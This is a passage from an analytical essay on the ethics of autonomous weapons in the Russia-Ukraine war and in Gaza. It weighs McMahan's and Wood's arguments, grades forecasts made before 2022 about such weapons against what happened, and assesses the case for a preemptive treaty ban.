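### McMahan's answer

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, denies that soldiers on the two sides are moral equals. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), he imagines an armed man who enters a house to hold a family captive and perhaps kill some of them. If one of the family picks up a weapon, the two threaten each other, but the intruder does not gain a right to shoot in self-defence. McMahan compares Russian soldiers to the intruder and Ukrainian soldiers, many of them civilians until the invasion, to the family. He thinks Russian soldiers who have been deceived by propaganda, or who fight under duress,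 deserve less blame but still act wrongly.

| Person attacked | Traditional view | McMahan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Russian soldier fighting in Ukraine | Legitimate target | Liable to attack |
| Ukrainian soldier defending Ukraine | Legitimate target | Not liable, with rare exceptions |
| Civilian whom a drone mistakes for a soldier | Not a legitimate target | Not liable |
| Russian civilian | Not a legitimate target | Perhaps liable to small harms, such as sanctions |

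In McMahan's theory, the cause matters mainly because Russia loses permissions. Ukraine may attack Russian soldiers even under the traditional view, but under McMahan's, Russia may not attack Ukrainian soldiers. In an earlier paper, reprinted by The Open University, McMahan adds that gains for an unjust cause cannot justify killing innocent people in the process. Using a drone with the same software and error rate could therefore be permissible for Ukraine and wrong for Russia, even if both attacked only military vehicles.

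None of this applies to a civilian hit by mistake. Liability depends on what a person has done, and a farmer whose tractor looks like an armoured vehicle has done nothing to become liable. In occupied territory, the farmer is also one of the people Ukraine is fighting to protect. McMahan says the deaths of liable Russian soldiers do not count when judging whether Ukraine's war is proportionate, but the farmer's death counts in full.

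Ukraine's government could borrow an argument McMahan makes about cluster munitions, which leave unexploded bomblets that can kill people years later. The ground war was then entirely on Ukrainian land, so the later risk would fall on Ukrainians, and arguably they should decide whether to accept it. The same argument might apply to autonomous drones. But the people most exposed to the drones live near the front or under occupation and have little or no say, and McMahan admits that people in Kyiv may see the war differently from those living amid the fighting. The argument also doesn't justify imposing the risk on civilians in Russia.

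McMahan considers an extreme case in which killing 500 adults in Moscow who support the war would make Russia withdraw from everywhere except Crimea. He leaves open whether this could be justified. The real attack on Belgorod was nothing like this case. McMahan says that if it was a reprisal against civilians, it was terrorism without any moral justification. The imagined case also depends on knowing who supports the war and that killing them would end it, and a drone's camera can't establish either.

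### The dignity of an invading soldier

Even if a Russian soldier is liable to attack, that does not refute the dignity objection to autonomous weapons, because someone can lose the right not to be killed and still have a right not to be killed in certain ways. For example, a soldier may shoot an attacker but may not torture him.

The soldier's part in an unjust invasion might still weaken the dignity objection. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, imagines someone trying to murder the foreman of a sewage works. The only way to save the foreman is to knock the attacker into a pool of sewage, where he will drown. Wood thinks this is plainly permissible, even though the death is undignified. Likewise, even if a robot's attack violates a Russian soldier's dignity, that violation may matter less than the lives of the people he threatens. The philosopher Leonard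 Kahn similarly finds an absolute ban implausible when an army could make limited use of such weapons for a good cause.

Wood's example is persuasive because nothing else would save the foreman. If a guard could drag the attacker away, drowning the attacker would be wrong. So Wood's reasoning supports using an autonomous drone only where a piloted one could not protect the same people, and a drone piloted over a cable often could.

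Wood also argues that soldiers can keep control over whether a machine attacks them. He imagines a ground robot that attacks only people who wear enemy uniform, visibly carry weapons and stand upright, and suggests that Ukraine could publish these conditions. A Russian soldier could then make himself safe by dropping his rifle. Wood compares someone who keeps advancing with the French knights who charged the English archers' sharpened stakes at Agincourt. But officers may punish a conscript for retreating, and a soldier lying wounded with a rifle strapped to him is safe only if the machine recognises that he is down.

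Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a weapon that he says Ukraine tested in 2024: "Everything it sees will be killed" (UNITED24 Media, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, August 2026). A weapon like that would ignore a soldier's surrender. On McMahan's account, a person is liable to harm when someone must suffer it and justice favours that person suffering it. Killing a soldier who has surrendered usually saves nobody, so the justice of Ukraine's cause would not excuse it.

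### Whether a machine can hold a permission to kill

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offer a version of the dignity objection that depends directly on the dispute between Walzer and McMahan. Their argument has four steps:

1. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be targeted by the other side's soldiers, so that both can protect their own people.
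2. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties in return, which requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. A machine has no projects of its own and cannot fear death, so it cannot have that understanding.
4. An officer who has permission to target an enemy cannot hand the task to something that could never hold the permission.

They compare the officer with an accountant, who may read a client's financial records but may not send them to another firm. On this view, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon wrongs even a soldier it correctly identifies.

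If McMahan is right, the argument fails at the first step. Russian soldiers, like the intruder, have forfeited their right not to be attacked by threatening innocent people, so it does not matter whether a machine could have received that right from them. Ukrainian soldiers have not given up theirs, so a Russian drone attack wrongs them whether or not the drone has a pilot. Skerker and colleagues say their account could still explain why many people find autonomous weapons repugnant, but explaining that feeling does not show that Ukraine should act on it.

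The first step is also doubtful for people who never volunteered. Skerker and colleagues say that conscripts require a more complex argument, which they do not give, and many soldiers on both sides of this war are conscripts. McMahan finds it absurd to suppose that people forced by an invasion to take up arms have consented to let the invaders kill them. Thomas Hurka, who defends a similar view of soldiers' rights, says it is clearest when both armies consist of volunteers.

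Skerker and colleagues also concede that a simple machine does not target anyone, so the person who launches it does the killing, as with a gun. This probably exempts most drones now in Ukraine from their objection, which is to future machines that could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. A cheap drone that matches camera images to a short list of objects falls far short of that standard. The objection therefore applies least to the crudest weapons, which are likely to be the most dangerous to civilians.

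### Saving soldiers, necessity and fairness

Bradley Strawser holds that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to needless risk. If McMahan is right, Ukraine's soldiers have done nothing to deserve attack, so the principle is especially strong in their case. Drone pilots are in danger too. Bendett and Kirichenko, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), report that Russian forces captured and executed nine Ukrainian drone operators in the Kursk region in October 2024. A drone that needs no pilot after launch could let its crew leave sooner.

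But the principle concerns needless risk, and protecting civilians requires soldiers to accept some risk. A pilot who stays at the controls long enough to see that a truck is full of villagers has taken that risk for a good reason. Autonomous weapons that attack warships at sea protect soldiers without shifting much danger to civilians. Using them on a road that families use to flee would be much harder to defend, because it would put more civilians in danger.

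A separate argument for autonomous weapons is that Ukraine needs them. In 2022, when Russia had roughly five times as many active military personnel as Ukraine, Wood proposed that autonomous weapons aimed at tanks and aircraft could hold some stretches of the front while Ukraine sent its soldiers elsewhere. Jamming adds to the need because it can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and an autonomous drone can keep operating without that link.

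McMahan calls a war necessary only if it is morally the best means to a just end, considering its chance of success and the harm it will do. Applied to a weapon, that test requires a comparison with whatever else the army could use:

- **Against jamming near the front,** terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable may be enough. Bendett and Kirichenko cite estimates that AI raised the success rate of FPV strikes from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. Much of that gain probably came from guidance, so it is not evidence that Ukraine needs machines to choose targets.
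- **Against fixed targets far away,** a drone can fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch.
- **Against military targets that move far behind the front,** such as missile launchers, neither method may work. Necessity is at its strongest here, provided the drone can tell a launcher from a fuel lorry.
- **Against a larger army,** Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a good reason to consider drones that select their own targets, at least on open ground with few civilians.

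Some Ukrainians also appeal to fairness. A drone pilot quoted by Bendett and Kirichenko warned that Russia might get ahead in autonomous drones, and said of the Russians that "they do not care how many innocent people they kill". It seems unfair to ask Ukraine to give up an effective weapon if Russia keeps using it, and that is a reason against a ban that only Ukraine would obey. But Ukraine owes the duty not to attack civilians to the civilians themselves, so the Russian army's violations do not release Ukraine from it.

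Russian tactics could make that duty harder to meet. Bendett and Kirichenko report that Russian troops have attacked in civilian cars, and ask what would happen if they dressed as civilians to fool Ukrainian software. Ukraine could respond by adding cars to its drones' target list, but that would endanger everyone who drove near the front. A pilot watching how a car behaves has a better chance than software of telling an assault from a family's escape, so in this case Russia's misconduct is a reason to keep people involved.

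Restraint also brings Ukraine some benefit. According to Braun, Neil Renic argues that Russian war crimes helped consolidate Western support for Ukraine, including supplies of equipment. A Ukrainian drone that killed civilians no one had chosen as targets could endanger that support.

### Sending weapons instead of troops

Wood's larger proposal is that other countries could send autonomous weapons to Ukraine instead of going to war themselves. NATO troops might have stopped the invasion early, but fighting Russia directly risked a much larger war. McMahan thinks the nuclear danger made intervening this way disproportionate. Wood argues that a weapon that holds ground without a foreign crew might do nearly as much good with less risk of escalation. Wood also has in mind massacres that outsiders failed to stop, as in Rwanda in 1994, when governments were reluctant to send troops because American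 soldiers had died in Somalia.

Wood's examples are modest. One is an autonomous version of the NLAW, an anti-tank missile that Ukraine has already used. The operator of the existing missile has to lock onto a vehicle before firing, but the autonomous version could find one after being fired in roughly the right direction. Another is a set of weapons that would attack enemy vehicles more than 20 kilometres inside Ukraine. Ukraine would announce this rule and make it impossible to override, so that Russia knew any vehicles advancing that far would be attacked.

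Telling friend from enemy would be difficult, because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Wood suggests that software could look for enemy markings, but crews can paint over those or copy the other side's. Removing the override might deter an invasion, but once fighting began, nobody could stop a weapon that was attacking Ukrainian tanks or a column of refugees. Russia would also learn from the published rule which vehicles and places to avoid. The idea is more convincing for missiles that search a small area for a few seconds than for machines that guard a region for months.

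The proposal also leaves Ukraine to answer the moral questions about how the weapons are used. A donor avoids risking its own troops, but because it supplied the weapon, it should still know how often the weapon picks the wrong target.

### If aggressors make the same argument

Weapons that help a defender can also help an invader. Wood replies that this is also true of artillery and aircraft. Wood also argues that heavy losses have not stopped Russia from fighting, so saving its soldiers' lives would hardly make it more aggressive. Blanchard and Taddeo add in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (2022) that nobody can reliably predict whether such weapons will lead to more wars or fewer, partly because new weapons change what war is like.

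Russia's drones are a better test than these forecasts. The strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows that an aggressor can use widely available parts to build a drone that picks its final aim point. Russia probably did not need Ukraine's example, because jamming gave both armies the same reason to develop such software. But Ukraine cannot say it held back entirely. Bendett and Kirichenko report that in 2023 it already claimed to be using autonomous drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight. Each army could point to the other when explaining its next step. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a reporter who has accompanied drone units describes this race as a moral descent too.

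Ukrainian restraint alone would therefore probably not have kept Russia from acquiring such drones, but it may still affect what other countries do. If Ukraine's supporters accept that a country fighting for survival may let machines choose human targets, other governments will say that they are fighting for survival too. Russia claimed self-defence when it invaded Ukraine.

Rules that favour the just side would be hard to apply because, as Skerker and colleagues point out, no international body has the power to settle which side is in the right and enforce its answer. A soldier deciding whether to launch a drone usually has only the government's word on which side that is. One can agree with McMahan that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers are not moral equals and still want the law to set the same limits for both armies, because a rule with an exception for just causes would restrain almost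 nobody.

### Whether Ukraine owes a justification

UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, asked this question in a headline in August 2026 and noted that some people see the debate as a peacetime luxury. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". That may well be how a threatened country will behave, but it does not show that everything the country does is right.

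Ukrainians who fight with drones disagree about AI targeting. The pilot who feared falling behind Russia thought the stakes were "monumental". Another told Bendett and Kirichenko that a pilot must identify the target before software takes over. The commander of a reconnaissance unit in the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade wanted AI targeting used only to guide munitions to coordinates that people had set. "It is probably unwise to entrust human lives to an algorithm," he said, though he thought AI might be better than tired or inexperienced people at detection and reconnaissance.

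These soldiers have as much reason as anyone to want effective weapons, so their caution is hard to dismiss. Ukraine has every right to defend itself against Russia, but it owes an explanation to the people its drones might hit by mistake, many of whom are its own citizens, and to the soldiers it orders to launch the drones.

Such an explanation would have to cover why a piloted drone could not do the job, how often the software picked the wrong object in tests, and what the software does when someone surrenders. Disclosing some of these details would help Russia hide its vehicles. But if dropping a rifle did stop an attack, Ukraine would have good reason to tell Russian soldiers, since some of them might drop theirs.

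## Which predictions made before 2022 came true

Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons often based their moral judgments on forecasts. For example, Sparrow's argument about responsibility would matter much less if armies could always keep a person in charge. Nine forecasts from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are specific enough to check against what happened there and in Gaza.

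For each of the nine forecasts, we ask what would have counted as success, what happened, and whether autonomy was the cause. A forecast fails if the predicted outcome came about for another reason. It is untested if the conditions for it never arose or nobody has the evidence. The forecasts about lost communications and stigma name a cause other than autonomy, so for those we ask whether that cause was responsible.

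| Prediction | Made in | What would count as success | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications would force autonomy | 2007 | Jamming leads armies to let machines choose targets | Partly borne out |
| Human control would shrink by small steps | 2008 | Machines take over one function after another, with no single decision to remove people | Borne out |
| Full autonomy would take 20 to 30 years | 2012 | No such weapon in use before about 2032 | Not borne out: crude versions came sooner |
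| Cheap autonomous weapons would spread quickly | 2015 | Many armies and armed groups use them routinely | Partly borne out |
| Machines would fail to tell civilians from combatants | 2008 | Weapons often attack civilians they have mistaken for fighters | Untested |
| Machines would behave better than soldiers | 2010 | Fewer wrongful deaths per strike in similar conditions | Untested |
| No one would be held responsible | 2007 | A machine's autonomy leaves nobody who can fairly answer for a wrong | Not borne out |
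| Wars would become easier to start | 2012 | A government starts a war it would otherwise have avoided | Untested |
| Stigma would restrain use | 2007 | An army that could use such weapons holds back for fear of disapproval | Partly borne out |

### What jamming forced armies to do

In 2007 Sparrow called the communications needed for human oversight "an obvious weak point" of robotic weapons, and listed enemy countermeasures and the loss of line of sight among the dangers. Both now cut the link to small drones in Ukraine, so the forecast described the mechanism more accurately than most in this literature.

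Heyns gave the same reason in 2013 but put speed first, arguing that people had in some respects become "the weakest link" because they react too slowly. Sparrow also expected people to be too slow for some decisions. In attacks on ground targets, speed has mattered less than either expected. A drone pilot usually has enough time to choose a tank but lacks a signal for the last few seconds of the flight.

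Sparrow was less accurate about what machines would take over. He predicted strong pressure to let them make the "choice of targets", but armies have responded to jamming mainly with terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable, which both leave that choice to a person. Dubovyk (2026) reports in *Russia Shifts Drone Tactics to Low-Altitude, Manually Controlled Strikes* that Russian forces increasingly use manually controlled drones that fly as low as 22 metres to get past Ukrainian radar and interceptors. Some drones do choose their own targets, but the shortage of soldiers explains Ukraine's interest in them at least as well as jamming does.

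### Small steps that came sooner than expected

In *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), Noel Sharkey warned that armies would deploy autonomous robots with little notice, because it was "likely to happen piecemeal". Heyns feared a "technology creep" that people would hardly notice. Ronald Arkin, who favours developing such weapons, agreed with the critics on this point and told the Naval Postgraduate School that autonomous systems were "creeping up on us".

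Events in Ukraine fit this forecast well. Software first steered drones into targets that pilots had marked, then began to point out possible targets, and by 2026 both armies were testing drones that made the final choice. Neither government announced a decision to take people out of the process. Small Wars Journal suggests that rules fall behind partly because armed forces write them for a piece of equipment before buying it, and a software update a week after the purchase may greatly expand what it can do.

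Heyns also pointed out that aeroplanes and drones were first used for surveillance, when governments ruled out using them to attack. He warned that "initial intentions are often cast aside". Ukraine's official position is that a human makes every decision to strike, but it has tested a drone in Crimea that picks its own targets.

The Israeli army's checks on Lavender's output reportedly shrank by steps too, but within weeks, whereas Heyns had imagined a gradual slide.

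Pilots still do most of the killing by drone. In July 2026 Ukraine said its drone operators had killed or wounded 418 Russian soldiers in 24 hours (Zakharchenko, 2026, *Ukraine Says Drone Forces Killed or Wounded 418 Russian Troops*). The figure is Ukraine's own and does not show how many of the drones had terminal guidance, but it is far larger than the handful of deaths anyone has attributed to drones that chose their own targets.

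The predicted timetable was too slow. Human Rights Watch (2012), announcing its report *Losing Humanity*, wrote that many experts expected fully autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, though some expected them sooner. Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote that technology was "moving rapidly in that direction". If Ukraine's account of the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia is right, a crude version was killing people within 14 years. If the Israeli Harpy counts as autonomous, such weapons already existed in 2012. The experts probably had in mind a machine that could do much of a soldier's job, but armies started using less capable ones.

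Military planners overestimated how soon ground robots would arrive. Sparrow described an American project to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, and Sharkey noted that Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Neither happened. As late as 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles. Autonomy advanced fastest in cheap drones rather than in the expensive ground robots planners had expected.

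### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 20,000 people eventually signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead, and that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They expected terrorists and warlords to buy them on the black market sooner or later.

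The signatories correctly predicted that autonomous weapons would be cheap. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was cheap and available through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The software can be cheap too. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers often start from free, open-source image-recognition programs and train small models on small sets of pictures, some of them from social media. The resulting models run on inexpensive chips. An enemy who captures a drone can copy the hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software harder to copy.

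Cheap parts also undermine a claim that accompanied the letter. The Conversation's *We must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015) argued that anyone who ignored a ban would "have to develop the technology themselves", because nobody would sell them the finished weapon. That may be true of finished weapons, but Russia could build its drones around a computer sold for many civilian purposes, so it had much less to develop than the article implied.

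An arms race has also begun, at least between Russia and Ukraine. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) mentions AI-enabled drones that attack supply lines behind the front, and Euromaidan Press reports that Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, thought his country had to win the race for full autonomy by 2027. The race came more from the two armies jamming each other's drones than from one power's ambition, the cause the signatories had expected.

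But autonomous weapons have not spread like the Kalashnikov. Eleven years after the letter, both armies use cheap FPV drones by the million, but people pilot them, and most drones with AI still need a person to choose the target. Mass-produced electronics made drones cheap, with or without autonomy. The fear that terrorists and warlords will get autonomous weapons may yet prove right, but a war between two states is a poor test of it.

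### Claims about conduct that nobody has tested

Sharkey wrote that autonomous robots "cannot reliably discriminate between combatants and non-combatants", and imagined a robot shooting a child who pointed her ice cream at it to share. Human Rights Watch made the same prediction in 2012. Testing this prediction would require armies to use autonomous weapons against people where fighters and civilians mix, and someone to record the mistakes. So far, the known uses have mostly been against objects or on stretches of the front with few civilians. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, so its software never had to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

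Sharkey also criticized a suggestion in a US Navy document that commanders should "let machines target machines" and leave people to target people. Sharkey argued that a robot cannot aim at a weapon without aiming at the person using it. That is true of a crewed tank but not of Russia's Shahed drones, which have no crew, and the interceptors used against them are among the most automated weapons in the war. The Navy document's idea works when the enemy's machines are also uncrewed, as is now common in the air over Ukraine.

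Arkin predicted that robots could end up "performing more ethically on the battlefield" than human soldiers. No army in either war has fielded the kind of robot he had in mind. Heyns summarised the hope as a machine that "can shoot second", which a small drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot do. The drones in Ukraine therefore neither confirm nor refute Arkin's prediction, and armies have not published the figures on civilian harm per strike needed to compare them with soldiers.

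Sharkey expected military public relations to calm opposition by promising an "artificial conscience". Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister and Ukraine's most prominent advocate of autonomy, has relied on the simpler argument that robots keep Ukrainian soldiers alive.

Heyns thought that robots might at least be easier to investigate than soldiers, because engineers could program them to leave "a digital trail". The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar left no video, according to its developer. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had much more to examine, partly because, according to Meduza, some of the other Russian drones had failed to explode and were largely intact. But Russia left this evidence by accident, whereas Heyns meant records that armies would keep on purpose.

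### Responsibility, easier wars and stigma

The reported facts don't support Sparrow's prediction that "no-one can justly be held responsible". Commanders in Gaza reportedly accepted a known error rate, and somebody in the Russian forces reportedly chose a gas station as a destination. Investigators could fairly hold these people to account if their governments allowed it. Hardly anyone has been punished for the air campaign in Gaza, but the lack of punishment doesn't show that Sparrow was right. Human Rights Watch predicted a more practical "accountability gap", in which courts would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible. So far few cases have got far enough to test this, and governments are just as reluctant to prosecute over ordinary bombing.

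This does not weaken Sparrow's philosophical argument, because it was about machines that learn from experience and act for reasons of their own. No weapon known to have flown in either war resembles those machines.

Human Rights Watch also warned in 2012 that replacing soldiers with machines could "make going to war easier", and Heyns agreed. Neither war can test this, because autonomous weapons had no known part in the start of either. Russia sent some 200,000 troops across the border in February 2022, according to Rickli and Mantellassi's *The War in Ukraine* (2024), more than a year before it put machine vision on its Lancet drones. They cite estimates of 100,000 Russian casualties in the battle for Bakhmut alone, so the prospect of heavy losses doesn't seem to have restrained Russia much in the first place.

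A better test would be a case in which a government sends machines where it has refused to send troops. Heyns foresaw such a case and argued that without public support for an invasion, the real alternative to using unmanned systems "may be not to use force at all". The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is closer to this than the war in Ukraine. But AI is only known to have helped find targets and plan strikes there, and nobody has shown that it affected the decision to go to war.

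The forecast about stigma is harder to judge. In 2007 Sparrow thought that armies might keep human approval partly to avoid "the public outcry" likely to follow if they let a machine kill. The manager of the American robot army project was quick to insist to Sparrow that humans would approve any use of lethal force. Ukraine gives similar assurances today. Its rule requiring human approval seems to have some effect, since the developer behind the 2024 test has argued for relaxing it.

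Other evidence suggests that the stigma is weak. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* reports that Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, told the Guardian "We strive for full autonomy". He later disclosed the tests in Crimea in a newspaper interview, which suggests he did not fear an outcry. Developers mostly say that fully autonomous weapons are rare because they are unreliable, not because using them would be shameful. If that is right, restraint may fade as the software improves. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". So far, stigma appears to have influenced Ukraine's official statements more than its weapons tests.

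### The software most authors overlooked

Nearly all these forecasts were about a weapon that picks a target and attacks it. The most disputed use of AI in either war came at an earlier stage, when Lavender reportedly marked people as militants. Even in Ukraine, AI may have replaced more human work in intelligence than in weapons. CSIS reported in 2025 that AI had replaced 99 per cent of the human labour in analysing audio and text for intelligence, including intercepted Russian messages. That figure probably comes from the officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed, so it may be too high.

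One reason for the oversight is that most critics saw human approval as the solution. According to Communications of the ACM, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped launch the 2015 letter, thought that AI could identify targets more accurately while humans still made "the final call", and that this would help prevent disasters like the *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. +972's sources later described roughly the same arrangement in Gaza, though Walsh was presumably thinking of accurate software and a person who really decides. The *Vincennes* is an awkward example, because by Heller's account the ship's combat system was right and the crew ignored it. Better identification helps only if people trust it to the right degree, and some of Lavender's users reportedly trusted it too much.

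The definitions had a similar effect. The 2015 letter excluded weapons "for which humans make all targeting decisions", and the Pentagon classed systems that recommend targets as semi-autonomous. Campaigners for a treaty need a weapon that lawyers can define, and a program that sorts phone records is much harder to define than an armed robot.

Of the writers who saw the problem, Sparrow deserves the most credit. In his paragraph on fighter pilots' software, he recognised that it is hard to assign responsibility "even when human beings have the last word". The same difficulty applies to the people who labelled Lavender's training data and set its threshold. But later writers mostly discussed Sparrow's example of a robot bomber instead.

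Human Rights Watch was partly right. In 2012 its arms director, Steve Goose, called human control "essential to minimizing civilian deaths", but the same announcement described the effectiveness of human oversight as "questionable". That doubt was about people who supervise robots, but it applies equally to people who approve target lists. Heyns had similar doubts about supervisors, and also expected states to use autonomous robots for targeted killing. Targeted killing did happen on a huge scale in Gaza, but autonomous robots did not carry it out.

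Other warnings came from outside the debate on killer robots or from its edges. They include the anthropologists' 2018 account of American strikes based on phone metadata and C. Anthony Pfaff's 2019 article on respect and decision support. None of these writers seems to have expected officers to approve dozens of names a day from a list of tens of thousands.

The omission also affects the grades. If the forecast about distinguishing civilians from combatants had been about targeting software, the reported 10 per cent error rate would support it, although the Israeli military disputes how the software was used.

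### Why the grades deserve caution

It is easy to find a prophet afterwards. If 100 writers each answer five yes-or-no questions about future wars by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right:

*100 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3*

Sparrow's account of the communications link looks like more than luck because it gives a reason that turned out to be correct. But people searching the old literature after the event tend to notice the passages that fit, and less successful forecasts are easily forgotten. Rickli and Mantellassi quote one such forecast, that "direct human participation in warfare is likely to be rare". In 2024, they still considered ammunition, traditional arms and the number and quality of soldiers among the most important factors in success.

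The forecasters weren't independent of one another either. Heyns cited Arkin, Sharkey and Human Rights Watch, so their agreement is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

Two wars are also a small and unusual sample. Ukraine has a long front with intense jamming and millions of cheap drones. In Gaza, one side had air supremacy and years of surveillance data on a small, enclosed territory. Neither war shows how autonomous submarines would behave, or what would happen if two great powers destroyed each other's communications satellites. Sparrow's argument about speed mostly concerned combat between advanced aircraft, which has been a small part of the fighting in both places. Rickli and Mantellassi warn against generalising from a single war that is still going on. They note that some analysts have exaggerated what is new because of the drones, while others have pointed to the trenches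 and said that nothing has changed.

Some people also gain from describing Ukraine as the future of war, so their forecasts are partly advertisements. In the University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, an anthropologist who studies the conflict says that "Most futurists get it wrong" and quotes the Ukrainian government inviting foreign arms makers "to co-create the future of warfare".

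The grades also depend on when they are given. In March 2025, sixteen months before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Anyone grading the forecasts then would have said that the experts who predicted a wait of 20 to 30 years might well be right.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Heyns worried that predictions about these weapons would influence how much governments invested in them and so become "self-fulfilling". A warning can instead prevent what it predicts if it leads an army to keep a person in charge, and the critic who gave it will then look mistaken because the army listened.

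## What became of the case for banning the weapons in advance

Many of the critics who made these forecasts wanted a treaty in place before armies used the weapons. The *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*, a 2023 appeal by the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross, described new rules as "a preventive measure" and asked governments to agree on them by 2026. By November 2026 both armies in Ukraine had reportedly used drones that choose their own targets, and governments had still not agreed to start negotiating.

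### The argument and what the wars did to it

The case for a preemptive ban rests on five premises. Campaigners say least about the last one, but the argument fails without it.

| Premise | Effect of the two wars |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons will foreseeably cause serious wrongs | Mostly unchanged |
| Armies neither use these weapons nor depend on them yet | First half removed, second half still largely true |
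| Armies give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it | Slightly strengthened |
| Waiting for proof of harm means waiting for victims | Strengthened |
| A ban would prevent more harm than it caused | Unchanged, for lack of figures |

After the strike on Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine's tests in Crimea, a ban can no longer come before first use. It could still come before general use, since most drones with AI need a person to pick the target. In August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called the weapons "already a reality", while a joint statement that month by the heads of the ICRC and the UN, reported in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, said that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. If the drone maker's account of the 2024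 test near Chasiv Yar is true, Ukraine had already let them do so.

Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the two organisations want to ban weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict. The argument for banning weapons in advance is still fairly strong for weapons that target people, because no army is known to depend on them, but it is weaker for drones that hunt vehicles or radar transmitters.

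The wars have hardly tested the forecast that machines would mistake civilians for fighters, so that harm is about as foreseeable as it was in 2022. The dignity objection doesn't depend on that forecast.

The premise about proof has gained the most support. Six years after the fighting in Libya, nobody has established whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone by itself, and the test near Chasiv Yar left no video. Investigators learned how the Zaporizhzhia drone worked only after three people had died. Governments that wait for proof before banning the weapons may therefore never get it, even after people have been killed.

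Defenders of autonomy can use the same reasoning against a ban. If Heller is right that machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, civilians will also die while governments wait for proof. Choosing between the two risks requires estimating how much harm a ban would prevent and how much it would cause, and no army has published the figures.

Dependence on autonomous weapons is one obstacle to a ban. A Ukrainian minister who wants AI on every frontline drone is unlikely to welcome a broad ban. But the United States also opposes a treaty, even though there is no sign that its forces rely on weapons that choose their own targets.

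### Blinding lasers and landmines

Supporters of a preemptive ban often cite blinding lasers. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against them before any army had put them into general use. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because they kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

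When more than 120 states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, the weapons were already in general use and had caused decades of civilian deaths and amputations. Supporters of a preemptive ban have to argue for it without such evidence. The mine ban was negotiated as a separate treaty because talks within the CCW had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 five European states that border Russia or its ally Belarus decided to leave the treaty because they wanted mines to help stop an invasion.

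A ban is therefore still possible after a weapon is in use, but countries whose armies think they need the weapon may refuse to join or may withdraw. Autonomous weapons are closer to blinding lasers than to landmines in how few armies use them, but armies expect them to be useful, more as they do landmines. They are also harder than either to distinguish from lawful equipment, because a software update can add target selection to a drone an army already owns.

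### What a treaty would cover

The CCW's expert group spent three years working out what a set of rules should contain. Its December draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The version the group adopted on 4 September 2026 excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and timing.

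Before the group adopted this version by consensus, its chair explained how to read the exclusion, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The exclusion applies when people choose a specific group of targets, such as an enemy formation they have identified. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack. On this reading, a drone that follows the tank its pilot marked falls outside the definition. The drone that reportedly looked for propane tanks at a gas station probably falls inside it, although the American definition leaves that case unclear.

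The chair added that a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for. The blinding-laser protocol instead applies to weapons based on their designed purpose. Judging a system by its capability stops a manufacturer from escaping the rules by advertising an autonomous weapon as a navigation aid. But inspectors cannot tell what a drone's software can do by looking at the drone, and the software's capability may change after the inspection.

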